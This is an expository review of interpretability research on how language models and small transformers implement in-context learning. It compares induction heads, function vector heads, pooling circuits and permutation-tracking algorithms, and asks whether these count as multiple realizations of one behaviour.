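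The two transformers are more alike. They start from nearly the same disc and seem to differ in how much they add to it, and networks with intermediate attention rates cover part of the range between them. For most purposes, they are better described as variants of one mechanism, but the distinction still matters for predicting which questions a network will get wrong after damage.

Language models may provide a clearer contrast. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model reuses its base-10 mechanism for ordinary addition. August is month 8, so the sum is 14, which the model presumably then has to convert to February. Training a small network only to add modulo 12 would not favour base 10.

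## In-context learning in language models: one behaviour or two?

Two small networks clearly share a behaviour if they give the same answer to every sum modulo 59. In-context learning is harder to define, because researchers have measured it in at least two ways. Some test whether a model can pick up a task from a few examples, while others test whether it predicts ordinary text better after it has read more of that text.

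Researchers also disagreed about the mechanism. Some credited induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Others credited function vector heads, which output a compact encoding of the task shown in the prompt. Part of the disagreement arose because researchers were measuring two behaviours under one name. If both sides were right about the same behaviour, that behaviour would be multiply realized.

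### The early case for induction heads

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues described both ways of measuring in-context learning and chose the one based on ordinary text. They measured how far a model's loss fell between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, averaged over many texts. The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token based on the text before it.

In transformers with at least two layers, this drop grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 within a short period early in training. A drop of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position (e^0.4 ≈ 1.5). Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, never improved much.

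Timing alone is weak evidence, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. They mixed the key at each position with the key at the position before it:

new k_j = s k_j + (1 − s) k_(j−1)

The model learns s, a number between 0 and 1 that controls the mixing. This mixing replaces the previous-token head, so induction needs only one layer. With this change, one-layer models now showed the improvement in in-context learning, and deeper models showed it earlier than before.

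The changes in the models' predictions also looked like induction. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, a model became better at completing "Dursleys", which appears several times. It became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

Ablations in small models without MLPs traced almost all of the drop in loss to induction heads. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their largest models and called the evidence there correlational. They also noted that models might first learn to combine heads from different layers during this period, which could produce induction heads and other mechanisms at the same time. Still, they proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models too, perhaps by matching tokens that are similar rather than identical.

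### Function vectors

The earlier prompt lists opposites and then gives "clean". The answer, "dirty", does not appear in the prompt, so a head that only copies tokens cannot supply it. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for heads that carry the information that the task is to give opposites.

1. They ran a model on many prompts with examples of one task and averaged each head's output at the final position.
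2. They shuffled the answers in other prompts, so that the examples no longer showed the task.
3. They inserted one head's average output into a run on a shuffled prompt and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, they took the ten heads with the largest effect across tasks and added up their average outputs for each task. They called each sum a function vector.

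Adding this vector to GPT-J's residual stream raised its accuracy on shuffled prompts from 39% to 91%, averaged over six tasks. With no examples, accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. Both comparisons include only questions the model could answer when given proper examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued a sentence that began by asking what a word means, it gave the word's opposite 55% of the time with the vector and 1.5% of the time without it.

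The vector had little effect when Todd and colleagues added it in late layers. This suggests that the vector selects a procedure that later layers carry out, rather than containing the answer itself.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson reached a similar result in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023) without singling out any heads. They gave a model examples followed by an irrelevant question, saved the activations at the final position in an intermediate layer, and transplanted them into a run that contained only the real question. Across 18 tasks, the models kept about 80–90% of their normal accuracy. Without the transplant, accuracy was 10–20%.

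Hendel and colleagues also tested what happens when the examples conflict with the transplanted vector. In one case, the examples turned verbs into the past tense, while the vector came from a task that turned them into "-ing" forms. The model produced the correct "-ing" form 95% of the time, so it relied mainly on the vector even though it could still attend to the examples.

Neither team showed that function vectors and induction heads are separate mechanisms. Todd and colleagues found that function vector heads attend mostly to the answers in the examples, much as induction heads do. But some of the function vector heads did not show the induction pattern on other repeated text.

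### Two scores for every head

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of attention head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Seven were Pythia models, four were GPT-2 models, and one was Llama 2. They gave every head two scores.

The induction score comes from the prefix-matching test on repeated random tokens, with r₁ to r₅₀ for the first 50 tokens and r′₁ to r′₅₀ for the repeat:

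S_I(a) = Σ A(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁), summed over i = 1 to 50

Here A(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁) is the share of head a's attention from r′ᵢ that goes to rᵢ₊₁. Yin and Steinhardt averaged the sum over 1,000 sequences and divided by the total attention to get a number between 0 and 1.

The function vector score is the measure that Todd and colleagues used:

S_FV(a) = P(y | shuffled prompt, with a's output replaced) − P(y | shuffled prompt)

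Here y is the right answer. Yin and Steinhardt averaged the score over many tasks, with 100 prompts for each.

They then listed the top 2% of heads on each score, which is about 20 heads in a model with 1,024. In seven of the 12 models, the two lists had no heads in common. In the other five, the lists shared 5–15% of their heads, or one to three out of 20. The function vector heads tended to be in slightly later layers.

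The induction and function vector scores were still correlated. In most models, function vector heads ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors. Removing a model's induction heads is therefore likely to remove some of its function vector activity too.

### Removing one kind of head and sparing the other

Yin and Steinhardt used mean ablation to remove between 1% and 20% of the heads in each model. They measured few-shot accuracy (how often the model answered correctly after ten examples) on 19 tasks not used to compute the function vector scores.

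At first, they removed the heads with the highest scores of each kind. Removing function vector heads did more damage than removing induction heads, especially in larger models, but removing induction heads still did more damage than removing random heads. The gap between the two kinds narrowed as they removed more heads. The two sets of removed heads also overlapped more as they grew, so these results didn't show that both kinds were important.

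To separate them, Yin and Steinhardt used "ablation with exclusion". When they removed induction heads, they spared any in the top 2% by function vector score, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads still reduced it greatly. Most of the apparent importance of induction heads had come from heads that scored highly on both measures.

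This could explain why some earlier studies found induction heads important even though they measured few-shot accuracy directly. The Llama-3-8B experiments described earlier are one example, although Yin and Steinhardt did not repeat them on that model.

The comparison slightly favours function vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt chose them for their effect on few-shot prompts but chose induction heads for where they attend in random text. Using different tasks for scoring and testing reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, because the prompts have the same format. However, the bias doesn't explain why removing induction heads did no more harm than removing random ones.

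The gap between the two kinds of head grew with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, they had similar effects on accuracy. This difference across model sizes is a better candidate for multiple realization than the dispute over which heads matter, because the tasks and the metric stay the same while the models depend on different heads.

This is not a clear case of multiple realizability, though. The smallest model and a large one may answer different questions correctly, so an average over 19 tasks could hide a difference in behaviour. The models also differ in ways other than size, and their function vector scores showed no clear trend with size. The scores were highest in the Pythia models with 1 and 1.4 billion parameters and very low in Llama 2. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that heads with longer output vectors, relative to the size of the model, might carry stronger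 function vectors.

### Why the two measures disagree

Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablations with the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, which they renamed token-loss difference:

token-loss difference = loss at token 50 − loss at token 500

The result was reversed. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this difference more than removing function vector heads did, although the gap narrowed in larger models.

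This is partly because the two measures use different inputs. A few-shot prompt ends with a question, and only the answer is scored. Token-loss difference is measured on ordinary text, where names and phrases often recur, so copying from earlier in the text helps a great deal.

Subtracting one loss from another can also hide damage to the model. Suppose a model's loss is 3.0 at token 50 and 2.6 at token 500, a difference of 0.4. If removing one group of heads adds 0.3 to both losses, the difference is still 0.4. If removing another group adds 0.05 at token 50 and 0.2 at token 500, the difference falls to 0.25. The second group would look more important, even though removing the first raised the loss more at both positions.

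Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found a similar pattern in a standard model with 3 billion parameters. When they removed 9% of its heads, choosing those with high function vector scores, the damage soon levelled off as the text went on, but when they removed induction heads instead, it kept growing. Removing function vector heads did more harm even late in the text. Token-loss difference nevertheless fell more when they removed induction heads, because it measures only how much the model gains from additional context.

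Few-shot learning and this gain from context are therefore two behaviours, with different inputs and metrics. If they depend on different heads, that is not multiple realization. Olsson and colleagues noted that the two measures were different but expected them to go together on average. Yin and Steinhardt's ablations show that they do not always go together.

### Heads that change during training

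Yin and Steinhardt also scored the heads of the seven Pythia models at eight points in training. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 out of 143,000, and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the heads that became function vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function vector scores rose. They never saw the reverse, since heads that ended as strong induction heads had low function vector scores throughout.

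They offer two explanations. One is that a head first learns induction, a simple copying mechanism, as a stepping stone to a more useful mechanism that replaces it. The other is that these heads implement both mechanisms, and their induction scores fall because their capacity is split between more tasks.

Yin and Steinhardt's ablations are evidence against the second explanation, because removing function vector heads that lack high induction scores still hurts few-shot accuracy. But the first explanation doesn't account for the function vector heads that never had high induction scores. Each explanation could be true of some heads.

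Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the time induction heads appeared, long before function vector heads did. A single model may therefore have two realizers of in-context learning, one early in training and another later. So far the evidence is only a match in timing, like much of the early evidence for induction heads. Removing induction heads from early versions of a model would test whether they cause the early improvement.

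Function vector heads may not all have the same effect either. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) reports tests on three Pythia models and divides these heads into "writers", which promote the task shown in the prompt, and "cancellers", which work against it.

### Copying tokens or copying roles

The two mechanisms may have more in common than their scores suggest. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) studied how Llama3-70B continues patterns of arbitrary tokens. For example, a prompt might contain "cat dog cat", "sun pen sun" and then "key map". The rule is ABA, so the next token should be "key". An ordinary induction head cannot find it, because there is no earlier "map" whose next token it could copy.

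Yang and colleagues found evidence of three steps.

1. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" compare the tokens within each example. The last token in "cat dog cat" matches the first, so these heads mark it as an A.
2. In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" attend from the end of the prompt to the last token of each complete example. They pick up its role, A, and predict that A comes next.
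3. In later layers, "retrieval heads" find the token that plays the role of A in the unfinished example, which is "key", and copy it.

Removing any of the three kinds of head quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. Removing other heads from the same layers had a comparable effect only after almost all the heads in the model were gone.

Yang and colleagues then found that the scores for symbolic induction had a correlation of only 0.13 with the older scores for ordinary induction, but 0.82 with those for function vectors. They concluded that symbolic induction heads and function vector heads are essentially the same heads, and that producing a function vector may be a kind of induction over roles instead of tokens.

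Both kinds of head predict what comes next from what followed in earlier cases, so on a coarse description they do the same thing. A finer description distinguishes the first kind, which works with tokens, from the second, which works with roles. The finer description is more useful here because it lets us predict that only the second kind can complete a pattern made of new tokens.

However, the correlation of 0.82 probably overstates the similarity. Yang and colleagues computed both the symbolic induction scores and the function vector scores by patching outputs at the end of ABA and ABB prompts, whereas the ordinary induction score measures attention in random text. Scores from similar tests on the same task are likely to correlate more strongly than scores from different tests. The symbolic heads' outputs also kept some information about the particular tokens, so the heads' roles were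 not completely abstract.

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) adds evidence from a different task, using prompts in which every sum is too high by one, such as 1 + 1 = 3. It reports heads that are arranged like an induction circuit but pass on a function, "add one", where an ordinary induction head would pass on a token. The same three groups of heads appeared in Llama-3, Llama-2 and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, although one group gave weaker and less consistent signals in Mistral.

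### Instructions instead of examples

A user can also get a model to name capital cities by telling it to, without giving examples. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the same heads identify the task from instructions as from examples.

They adapted Todd and colleagues' method to instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". They replaced the instruction with text unrelated to the task, such as a passage on another subject or an instruction for a different task, rather than shuffling examples. Adding the resulting function vectors to models given only the question raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best cases.

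But most of the heads were different. Davidson and colleagues listed the 20 most important heads for examples and the 20 most important for instructions. The lists shared seven heads in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models and four in the 8-billion-parameter ones. Two random lists of 20 would usually share one head or none, so the models do use some of the same machinery for both.

The true overlap could be larger, because the top heads for instructions had much smaller individual effects than those for examples. If a model spreads the work of reading instructions over many heads, the top 20 will include only part of the mechanism.

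Davidson and colleagues also built function vectors by choosing heads with one kind of prompt, either instructions or examples, and recording their outputs on the other. These vectors all worked less well than the normal ones. In most cases, heads chosen with instructions worked better on examples than heads chosen with examples did on instructions. The instruction heads therefore seem to play a minor part in learning from examples, and the example heads a smaller part in following instructions.

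If naming a country's capital counts as one behaviour whether the prompt gives examples or an instruction, a single model appears to have two partly different mechanisms for it. The mechanisms may differ only in how the model works out which task to do. Function vectors take effect through later layers, and both mechanisms could use the same later layers to look up that the capital of Egypt is Cairo.

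Language models normally become good at following instructions through additional training after they have learned to predict text. Davidson and colleagues took instruction vectors from models with this additional training and added them to the original versions. This raised accuracy substantially in three of the original models but did little in the two smaller Llama models. At least some models can therefore act on an instruction vector before they have learned to produce a good one.

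### Changing the architecture and the training data

Kapl and colleagues compared their standard 36-layer model with two models that reuse layers. The "depth-grown" model started with four layers. During training, the researchers repeatedly copied the middle four layers until the model had 36, and each copy then continued to learn separately. The "looped" model has 28 different layers but runs eight of them twice, for a total of 36 steps. The researchers trained all three models on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order.

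Growing the model by copying parts of it increased its number of induction heads. Kapl and colleagues traced the 12 strongest back through the copying and found that ten descended from two heads that were already strong before the first copy.

They then removed heads using Yin and Steinhardt's exclusion rule. When they removed a large enough share of the induction heads, the grown and looped models lost more few-shot performance and more of their token-loss difference than the standard model, so both relied more on induction heads than it did. But in all three models, removing function vector heads still reduced few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did.

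It is hard to say whether this shift is large enough to count as a difference in mechanism. Polger and Shapiro's fourth condition requires a difference that goes beyond normal variation. Kapl and colleagues trained each language model only once, so we don't know how much the balance would vary between standard models trained with different seeds.

Training data can also change how much a model depends on its induction heads. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to encourage induction by adding snippets to the training text, each with 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. They added many snippets early in training and gradually reduced the number to zero. They used the same amount of computation to train models with and without snippets.

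The snippets caused induction heads to appear in earlier layers in the two smaller model sizes. The snippets did not reliably improve few-shot learning. Scores on standard tests were about the same, and on simple tasks like those of Todd and colleagues, the largest model did better when it was trained only on natural text.

Sabry and Belz then removed the strongest induction heads in each layer, or the same number of random heads, and measured the change in the models' scores on the simple tasks.

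| Parameters | Natural text, induction heads removed | Natural text, random heads removed | Snippets added, induction heads removed | Snippets added, random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

The models trained only on natural text lost more performance when their induction heads were removed. Sabry and Belz suggest that the snippets produced spare induction heads, so removing the strongest ones mattered less. The figures for the smallest model are very noisy, since removing random heads improved its score by 17%. At the largest size, the model trained on natural text also had the stronger induction heads, which may be why it depended on them more.

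These losses seem to conflict with Yin and Steinhardt's finding that induction heads hardly matter for few-shot accuracy in models above a billion parameters. But Sabry and Belz did not exclude function vector heads from their ablations, so some of the loss may come from heads that do both jobs. Their models are also no larger than the size at which Yin and Steinhardt found that removing induction heads made little difference.

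## In-context learning in small transformers: how training selects a mechanism

Large language models are expensive to train, so researchers rarely train the same one many times with different seeds. They can afford to retrain small transformers many times while changing only the data, the starting weights or how fast one part learns. These experiments can show what determines which mechanism a network learns.

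The most detailed study is Gibson, Cui and Reddy's *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026). They chose a task for which they could calculate the best possible predictions exactly, then traced the circuits that produced the networks' own predictions.

### Four ways to predict the next state

A Markov chain is a random process that moves between states, where the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. The chains in this study have 10 states, so each is defined by a table of 100 probabilities, one for every possible move. Before training, the researchers draw K of these tables at random. Each training sequence comes from one of the K chains and runs for up to 256 states. A two-layer transformer is trained to predict every next state, with no label showing which chain produced the sequence.

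The network could memorise the K tables, work out which one probably produced the sequence, and look up the answer. Or it could estimate the probabilities from the sequence alone, which also works for chains not in the training set. Either approach could use the frequencies of single states or of pairs of neighbouring states, which gives four ideal predictors.

| | From single states | From pairs |
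|---|---|---|
| Generalising | 1-Gen predicts each state in proportion to how often it has appeared | 2-Gen predicts from what followed earlier occurrences of the current state |
| Memorising | 1-Mem identifies the chain from how often each state appears, then uses its table | 2-Mem identifies the chain from the pairs, then uses its table |

For example, 2-Gen gives the next state τ, when the current state is μ, the probability

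P(τ | μ) = (m + 1) / (n + 10)

where n is the number of times μ has appeared before and m is the number of times τ followed it. If state 3 has appeared 20 times and state 7 followed it 12 times, 2-Gen gives 7 a probability of 13/30, or 43%. If 7 makes up 30 of the 200 states so far, 1-Gen gives it only 31/210, or 15%.

No predictor does better than 2-Gen on new chains. On the training chains, 2-Mem is better because recognising a familiar chain takes less evidence than estimating an unfamiliar one. With 128 chains, 2-Mem nearly reaches its best performance after about 100 states, while 2-Gen needs roughly 10,000 to do about as well.

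At almost every point in training, each transformer's predictions were close to those of one of the four. All the transformers began with 1-Gen. When K was small, they moved to 1-Mem and then gradually to 2-Mem. When K was large, they switched abruptly to 2-Gen. When K was intermediate, they reached 2-Gen first and later drifted to 2-Mem.

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, had already mapped these four phases on nearly the same task. They identified the phases mainly from the networks' outputs. One test shuffled the states in a sequence, which keeps the frequency of each state but destroys the information in the pairs. If a network's predictions got much worse, it had been relying on pairs. Tests like this show which information a network uses, but two circuits could use the same information in different ways.

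### Matching and pooling

To find the circuits, Gibson and colleagues treated the network as a set of connections between its attention layers, MLPs and output. They applied mean ablation to one connection at a time. They then applied it to all the connections outside each proposed circuit at once, to check that the circuit could produce most of the behaviour on its own.

The circuit for 2-Gen is a *statistical* induction head. Like the induction heads described earlier, it pairs each state with the one before it and then attends to the positions that followed earlier occurrences of the current state. It also averages over all the matches. If the current state is 3, and 7 followed 3 in 12 of 20 earlier cases, about 60% of the attention goes to 7s. The rest of the network turns this average into probabilities.

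The circuit for 2-Mem also begins by forming pairs, but it never looks for matches.

1. The first MLP turns each pair into a vector, λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ).
2. The second attention layer spreads its attention across the whole sequence and averages these vectors: φ = (1/n) Σ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ).
3. The second MLP combines φ with the current state to produce the prediction.

Gibson and colleagues call φ a task vector, and it plays a role similar to that of function vectors in language models.

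The first MLP is essential because it is non-linear and can give every pair of states its own vector, so that the average reflects how often each pair occurred. If a pair's vector were just the sum of a vector for the previous state and a vector for the current state, the sequences ABABABAB and AABBAABB would have almost identical averages, because they contain A and B equally often. Yet A is always followed by B in the first sequence and only half the time in the second.

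To test whether φ identifies the chain, the researchers took a network trained on 128 chains, ran it on a sequence from chain A, and saved the output of the second attention layer. They then inserted this output while the network processed a sequence from chain B. The network predicted the next state by applying chain A's probabilities to the current state in the B sequence. So the second MLP gets the chain's identity from φ and the current state by a separate route.

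This simple explanation works best when K is small. In the networks trained on 64 and 128 chains, the researchers had to add many more connections before the circuit alone performed well, although the patching result held in both.

### A race that the seed can decide

The first threshold, where networks switch from 1-Mem to 2-Gen as their second strategy, was at about K = 94. The researchers located it by checking whether the second layer's induction-style attention rose above 0.45 at any point in training.

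At K = 94 they trained 64 networks that differed only in their seeds. The networks split into two groups. Those in one group formed an induction head early, and those in the other still had none after 50,000 training steps. Hardly any fell in between. The architecture and the task were the same for all 64, so near this threshold the seed alone can determine which mechanism a small network develops. (Whether larger models vary as much from seed to seed is a separate question.)

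Gibson and colleagues explain the split as a race. Suppose the network's prediction is a mixture of the predictions of two circuits, a and b:

prediction = θ × (prediction of a) + (1 − θ) × (prediction of b)

Training raises θ whenever circuit a gives the correct state a higher probability than circuit b does. θ also scales the gradient that reaches a, while 1 − θ scales the gradient that reaches b. If θ rises to 0.9, a's gradient is multiplied by 0.9 and b's by 0.1. A small early lead therefore grows, even if the other circuit would eventually have made better predictions.

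Memorising takes longer when there are more chains, but the induction head takes about the same time to form however many there are. The induction head's two main parts, attention to the previous state and matching, are of little use without each other, so the loss barely changes while both are weak and then drops suddenly. The researchers analysed a simplified transformer and found that small regularities in the data slowly strengthen both parts. One of these regularities is that a random chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to the state it was in two steps earlier. When they removed it, attention to the previous state grew much more slowly at first, as their theory predicted.

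They also changed how quickly the full transformer learned each competing mechanism. Cutting the gradient on the first layer's previous-state attention to a tenth of its normal size slowed the induction head, and the threshold roughly doubled. They then sped up memorisation by giving the second MLP a learned label for the chain that had produced the sequence, and the threshold rose about tenfold.

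Cutting the gradient has the smaller effect, but it is better evidence for a race because it changes only how fast one part learns, leaving the data, the architecture and the possible solutions the same. Supplying the label makes memorising easier as well as faster, because the network no longer has to identify the chain.

A mathematical result supports the idea that one circuit can slow another. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, studied a two-layer transformer that can either memorise which token usually goes with which or form an induction head. They proved that once the network has memorised the usual pairs, the gradient for the induction head shrinks by a factor of about

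f_r + (1 − f_r) f_v

Here f_r is the share of questions about rare tokens, which the network cannot memorise, and f_v is the share of the remaining questions whose answer differs from the usual one. If f_r is 10% and f_v is 20%, the factor is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. The induction head still forms, but later. The induction head's gradient is stronger when the data has more rare tokens or more exceptions.

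### Why a network that generalises may start to memorise

When K is above 94 but not too large, the network learns the induction head first. Further training then gradually replaces it with 2-Mem, which has a lower loss on the training chains. As this happens, the network gets better at the chains it has seen and worse at new ones.

The network takes longer to switch from generalising to memorising as K increases. Gibson and colleagues measured the time from when 2-Gen appeared to when the training loss fell below the lowest that 2-Gen could achieve. The times fitted a curve that goes to infinity at about K = 7,000, the second threshold. They expect the network to keep generalising above this threshold, however long it trains. A separate estimate, based on the share of chains that the network memorises, put the threshold at about 5,000. Both figures are extrapolations, so it is less certain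 that this threshold exists than that the one at 94 does.

The likely cause is limited capacity. In a simplified version of the pooling circuit, removing one of the second MLP's two hidden layers cut the threshold by a factor of about ten, while removing a layer from the first MLP made almost no difference. This suggests that recognising thousands of chains is easier than storing all their tables.

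Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, offer a more abstract explanation. They treat training as if it were an ideal learner weighing up two hypotheses, a memorising predictor and a generalising one:

log odds of memorising = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ΔC

N is the amount of training, ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is than the generalising predictor's, and ΔC is a penalty for its greater complexity. Complexity is estimated by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. Early in training, the penalty dominates and the network generalises. As N grows, the advantage in loss outweighs the penalty and the network switches to memorising. With more tasks, the memorising predictor has to store more, so the penalty is larger and the switch comes later.

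The formula has only three free parameters: α, γ and an exponent β inside ΔC. When fitted to 11 training runs, it predicted the outputs of small transformers very well on three tasks. On linear regression, for example, it explained an average of 97% of the variance.

But the formula describes outputs rather than circuits, and nothing in it depends on the seed, so it cannot predict which of the 64 networks at K = 94 will form an induction head. It also would not have predicted that slowing one attention pattern moves the threshold, because this doesn't change either predictor's loss or complexity. One could refit the three parameters afterwards, but the explanation would then come from the race rather than the formula.

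The two accounts also differ on what happens when the number of tasks is very large. On a simpler task, Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks kept moving slowly towards memorising even when the number of tasks was high. They think memorisation could take infinitely long if the two predictors' outputs became nearly identical. Gibson and colleagues expect memorisation to stop because the network runs out of capacity. An experiment would have to run for a very long time to show whether a network had stopped moving towards memorising or was still moving very slowly.

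The figures of 94 and 7,000 depend on the experimental setup. When Park and colleagues made their transformer's vectors four times as wide, it needed 16 times as many chains (1,024) before 2-Gen appeared. Wurgaft and colleagues likewise found that networks with wider MLPs memorised more. In Park and colleagues' experiments, 2-Gen almost never appeared with two states instead of ten, even with 2,048 chains, because such small tables are easy to memorise. When each token encoded the latest transition as well as the state, the 1-Mem phase disappeared because the network no longer had to construct the pairs itself.

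### Which cases are multiple realization

The model's predictions differ across the four phases, so the phases are not four realizers of one behaviour. They share a behaviour only if it is described as coarsely as "uses the context to predict the next state".

Testing on a narrow set of inputs can hide these differences. Given a long enough sequence from one of the training chains, 1-Mem, 2-Mem and 2-Gen all arrive at the chain's true probabilities, so someone who tested only on such sequences might report one behaviour with three mechanisms. Testing on a sequence from a new chain would distinguish 2-Gen from the other two.

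In a stricter case from the same study, Gibson and colleagues found in two experiments that the pooling circuit can do more than memorise, and can match 2-Gen on new chains without an induction head.

The first experiment used the simplified pooling circuit, which receives the pairs ready-made, always averages over the whole sequence, and cannot form an induction head. As the number of training chains grew very large, its loss approached that of 2-Gen on both old and new chains, but only if the task vector had at least about 100 dimensions. The second experiment used the full transformer, but with its second attention layer forced to attend equally to every position, which rules out matching. When the transformer's vectors had about 100 dimensions, all four phases appeared, including 2-Gen.

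The figure of 100 comes from the order of the steps. An induction head uses the current state to select positions before it averages, so the average only has to convey the 10 probabilities relevant to that state. The pooling circuit averages before it uses the current state, so its vector has to hold the whole 10 × 10 table, but the standard network in the study had only 64 dimensions.

When K was small, the stripped-down network memorised the chains even if its vector was large enough to hold the table it needed to generalise. Its second MLP was also more powerful than the standard transformer's, with two hidden layers instead of one.

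Under these conditions, the behaviour "predicts new chains about as well as 2-Gen" has two realizers, which produce it in different ways. Forcing the second attention layer to attend evenly would break an induction head but leave the pooling circuit intact. Patching should also distinguish them. Moving the pooled vector from one sequence to another should transfer information about the chain but not the current state, whereas moving an induction head's output should transfer a nearly finished prediction that already depends on the first sequence's current state.

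However, the full transformer generalised by pooling only after the researchers had blocked induction heads. When both mechanisms were available, the networks that generalised formed induction heads. The result shows that training can produce either mechanism, but it does not show that two ordinary training runs will differ in this way.

The pooling circuit may also store different information when it generalises. In the memorising networks, the task vector mainly encoded which of the K chains was likely, rather than the pair frequencies. A new chain is not among the K, so a task vector that supports accurate predictions for it must carry information about the pairs.

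The induction heads also varied, though less. In the textbook version, the second attention layer reads the states directly from the residual stream, but in the traced networks it read them mostly after the first MLP had processed them. Gibson and colleagues call the two arrangements "functionally degenerate". Both match the current state against earlier ones and average what followed, so they are better classed as variants of one mechanism.

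### Competitors that share parts

Circuits that compete during training can share parts. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers without MLPs to label handwritten characters. Each prompt showed two characters with their labels, followed by a third character of the same type as one of them. Each type of character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either copy the label from the matching example or use the label it had learned for that type.

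Both strategies give the right answer on every prompt of this kind, so to tell the strategies apart, the researchers swapped the two labels in the prompt. Early in training, the networks followed the prompt and gave the swapped label. Later they gave the learned label, but only when it appeared somewhere in the prompt. They used their second-layer heads to find and copy it rather than simply recalling it.

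Two mechanisms produced one behaviour, labelling the characters in the training prompts, at different times in the same network. The mechanisms shared their second layer. When Singh and colleagues took networks saved partway through training and gave them the final network's second layer, the networks behaved much as before. The first layer changed, as its heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one. An experimenter who ablated only second-layer heads could easily conclude that the mechanism had stayed the same.

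Sharing second-layer heads also explains why the networks learned to follow the prompt at all, given that they later stopped doing so. That strategy could not form quickly by itself in this setting, and depended on heads that were also developing for the other strategy. The researchers call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition".

Copies of the same mechanism can also compete. An induction head needs two attention heads in different layers, so a three-layer transformer with one head per layer can form one from the heads in layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. Musat and colleagues varied two of the starting weights and recorded which version the model learned.

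Training did not always select the version with the largest starting weight. The version in layers 1 and 2 emerged only when both its own starting weight and that of the version in layers 2 and 3 were large. According to the researchers, the 2-and-3 version suppresses the 1-and-3 version, which allows the 1-and-2 version to develop. All three run the same algorithm in different layers, so this is variation within one mechanism. But it shows how hard it can be to predict the outcome of training from the starting weights, even when only two of them vary.

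### Two ways to keep track of permutations

Training can produce two mechanisms even when nobody blocks either one, and the clearest case comes from a different task. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models on sequences of 100 permutations of three or five objects. After each permutation, the model had to give the current order.

Applying the permutations one at a time would take a layer for each step. The models instead learned one of two shortcuts. The *associative* algorithm relies on the fact that one can group permutations freely, as long as they stay in order:

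a b c d = (a b)(c d)

One layer combines neighbouring permutations into pairs, the next combines pairs into groups of four, and so on. Seven such layers can combine up to 128 permutations, which is enough for the 100 in a sequence.

The *parity-associative* algorithm first determines whether the whole sequence of permutations amounts to an odd or even number of swaps. Each permutation is itself either odd or even, so the model only has to count the odd ones and check whether the total is odd. This rules out half the possible orders, leaving three of the six for three objects. The model then identifies the correct order among those left by combining permutations in groups, much as in the first algorithm.

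In the parity models, some early attention heads attended to the odd permutations, and a linear probe could read the parity from the activations well before the last layer. Li and colleagues found no such heads in the associative models. Patching results also differed between the two kinds. In the middle layers of the parity models, restoring part of a sequence could recover most of the answer but leave its parity wrong.

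Both kinds of model were almost perfect on sequences up to about the length they had trained on. On longer sequences, the associative models generally stayed accurate for longer, while the parity models still got the parity right after they began to get the order wrong. The behaviour therefore has two realizers if it is defined as giving the right order for up to about 100 permutations, but if the inputs include much longer sequences, the models differ in behaviour as well as mechanism.

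There is good reason to include the parity step when describing these models, because it affects the answer and knowing about it helps predict which errors a model will make on long sequences. At a coarser level of description, both kinds combine permutations in groups.

Sometimes the order of the training data alone determined which algorithm a model learned. Across many runs, architecture and starting weights mattered most, and model size mattered little. GPT-2 models learned the associative algorithm about as often as the parity algorithm, whether or not they had been pretrained on ordinary text. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had been pretrained and the parity algorithm if they started from random weights.

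Li and colleagues could also influence which algorithm a model learned. Models trained to predict only the parity before starting the full task learned the parity algorithm, even if they were pretrained Pythia models that would normally have learned the associative one. Models that started from random weights always learned the associative algorithm if they were first trained to predict the next item in artificial documents where certain permutations tended to occur together. When the items in the documents were completely random, this training did not change the proportion of models that learned each algorithm, so extra training alone was not the cause.

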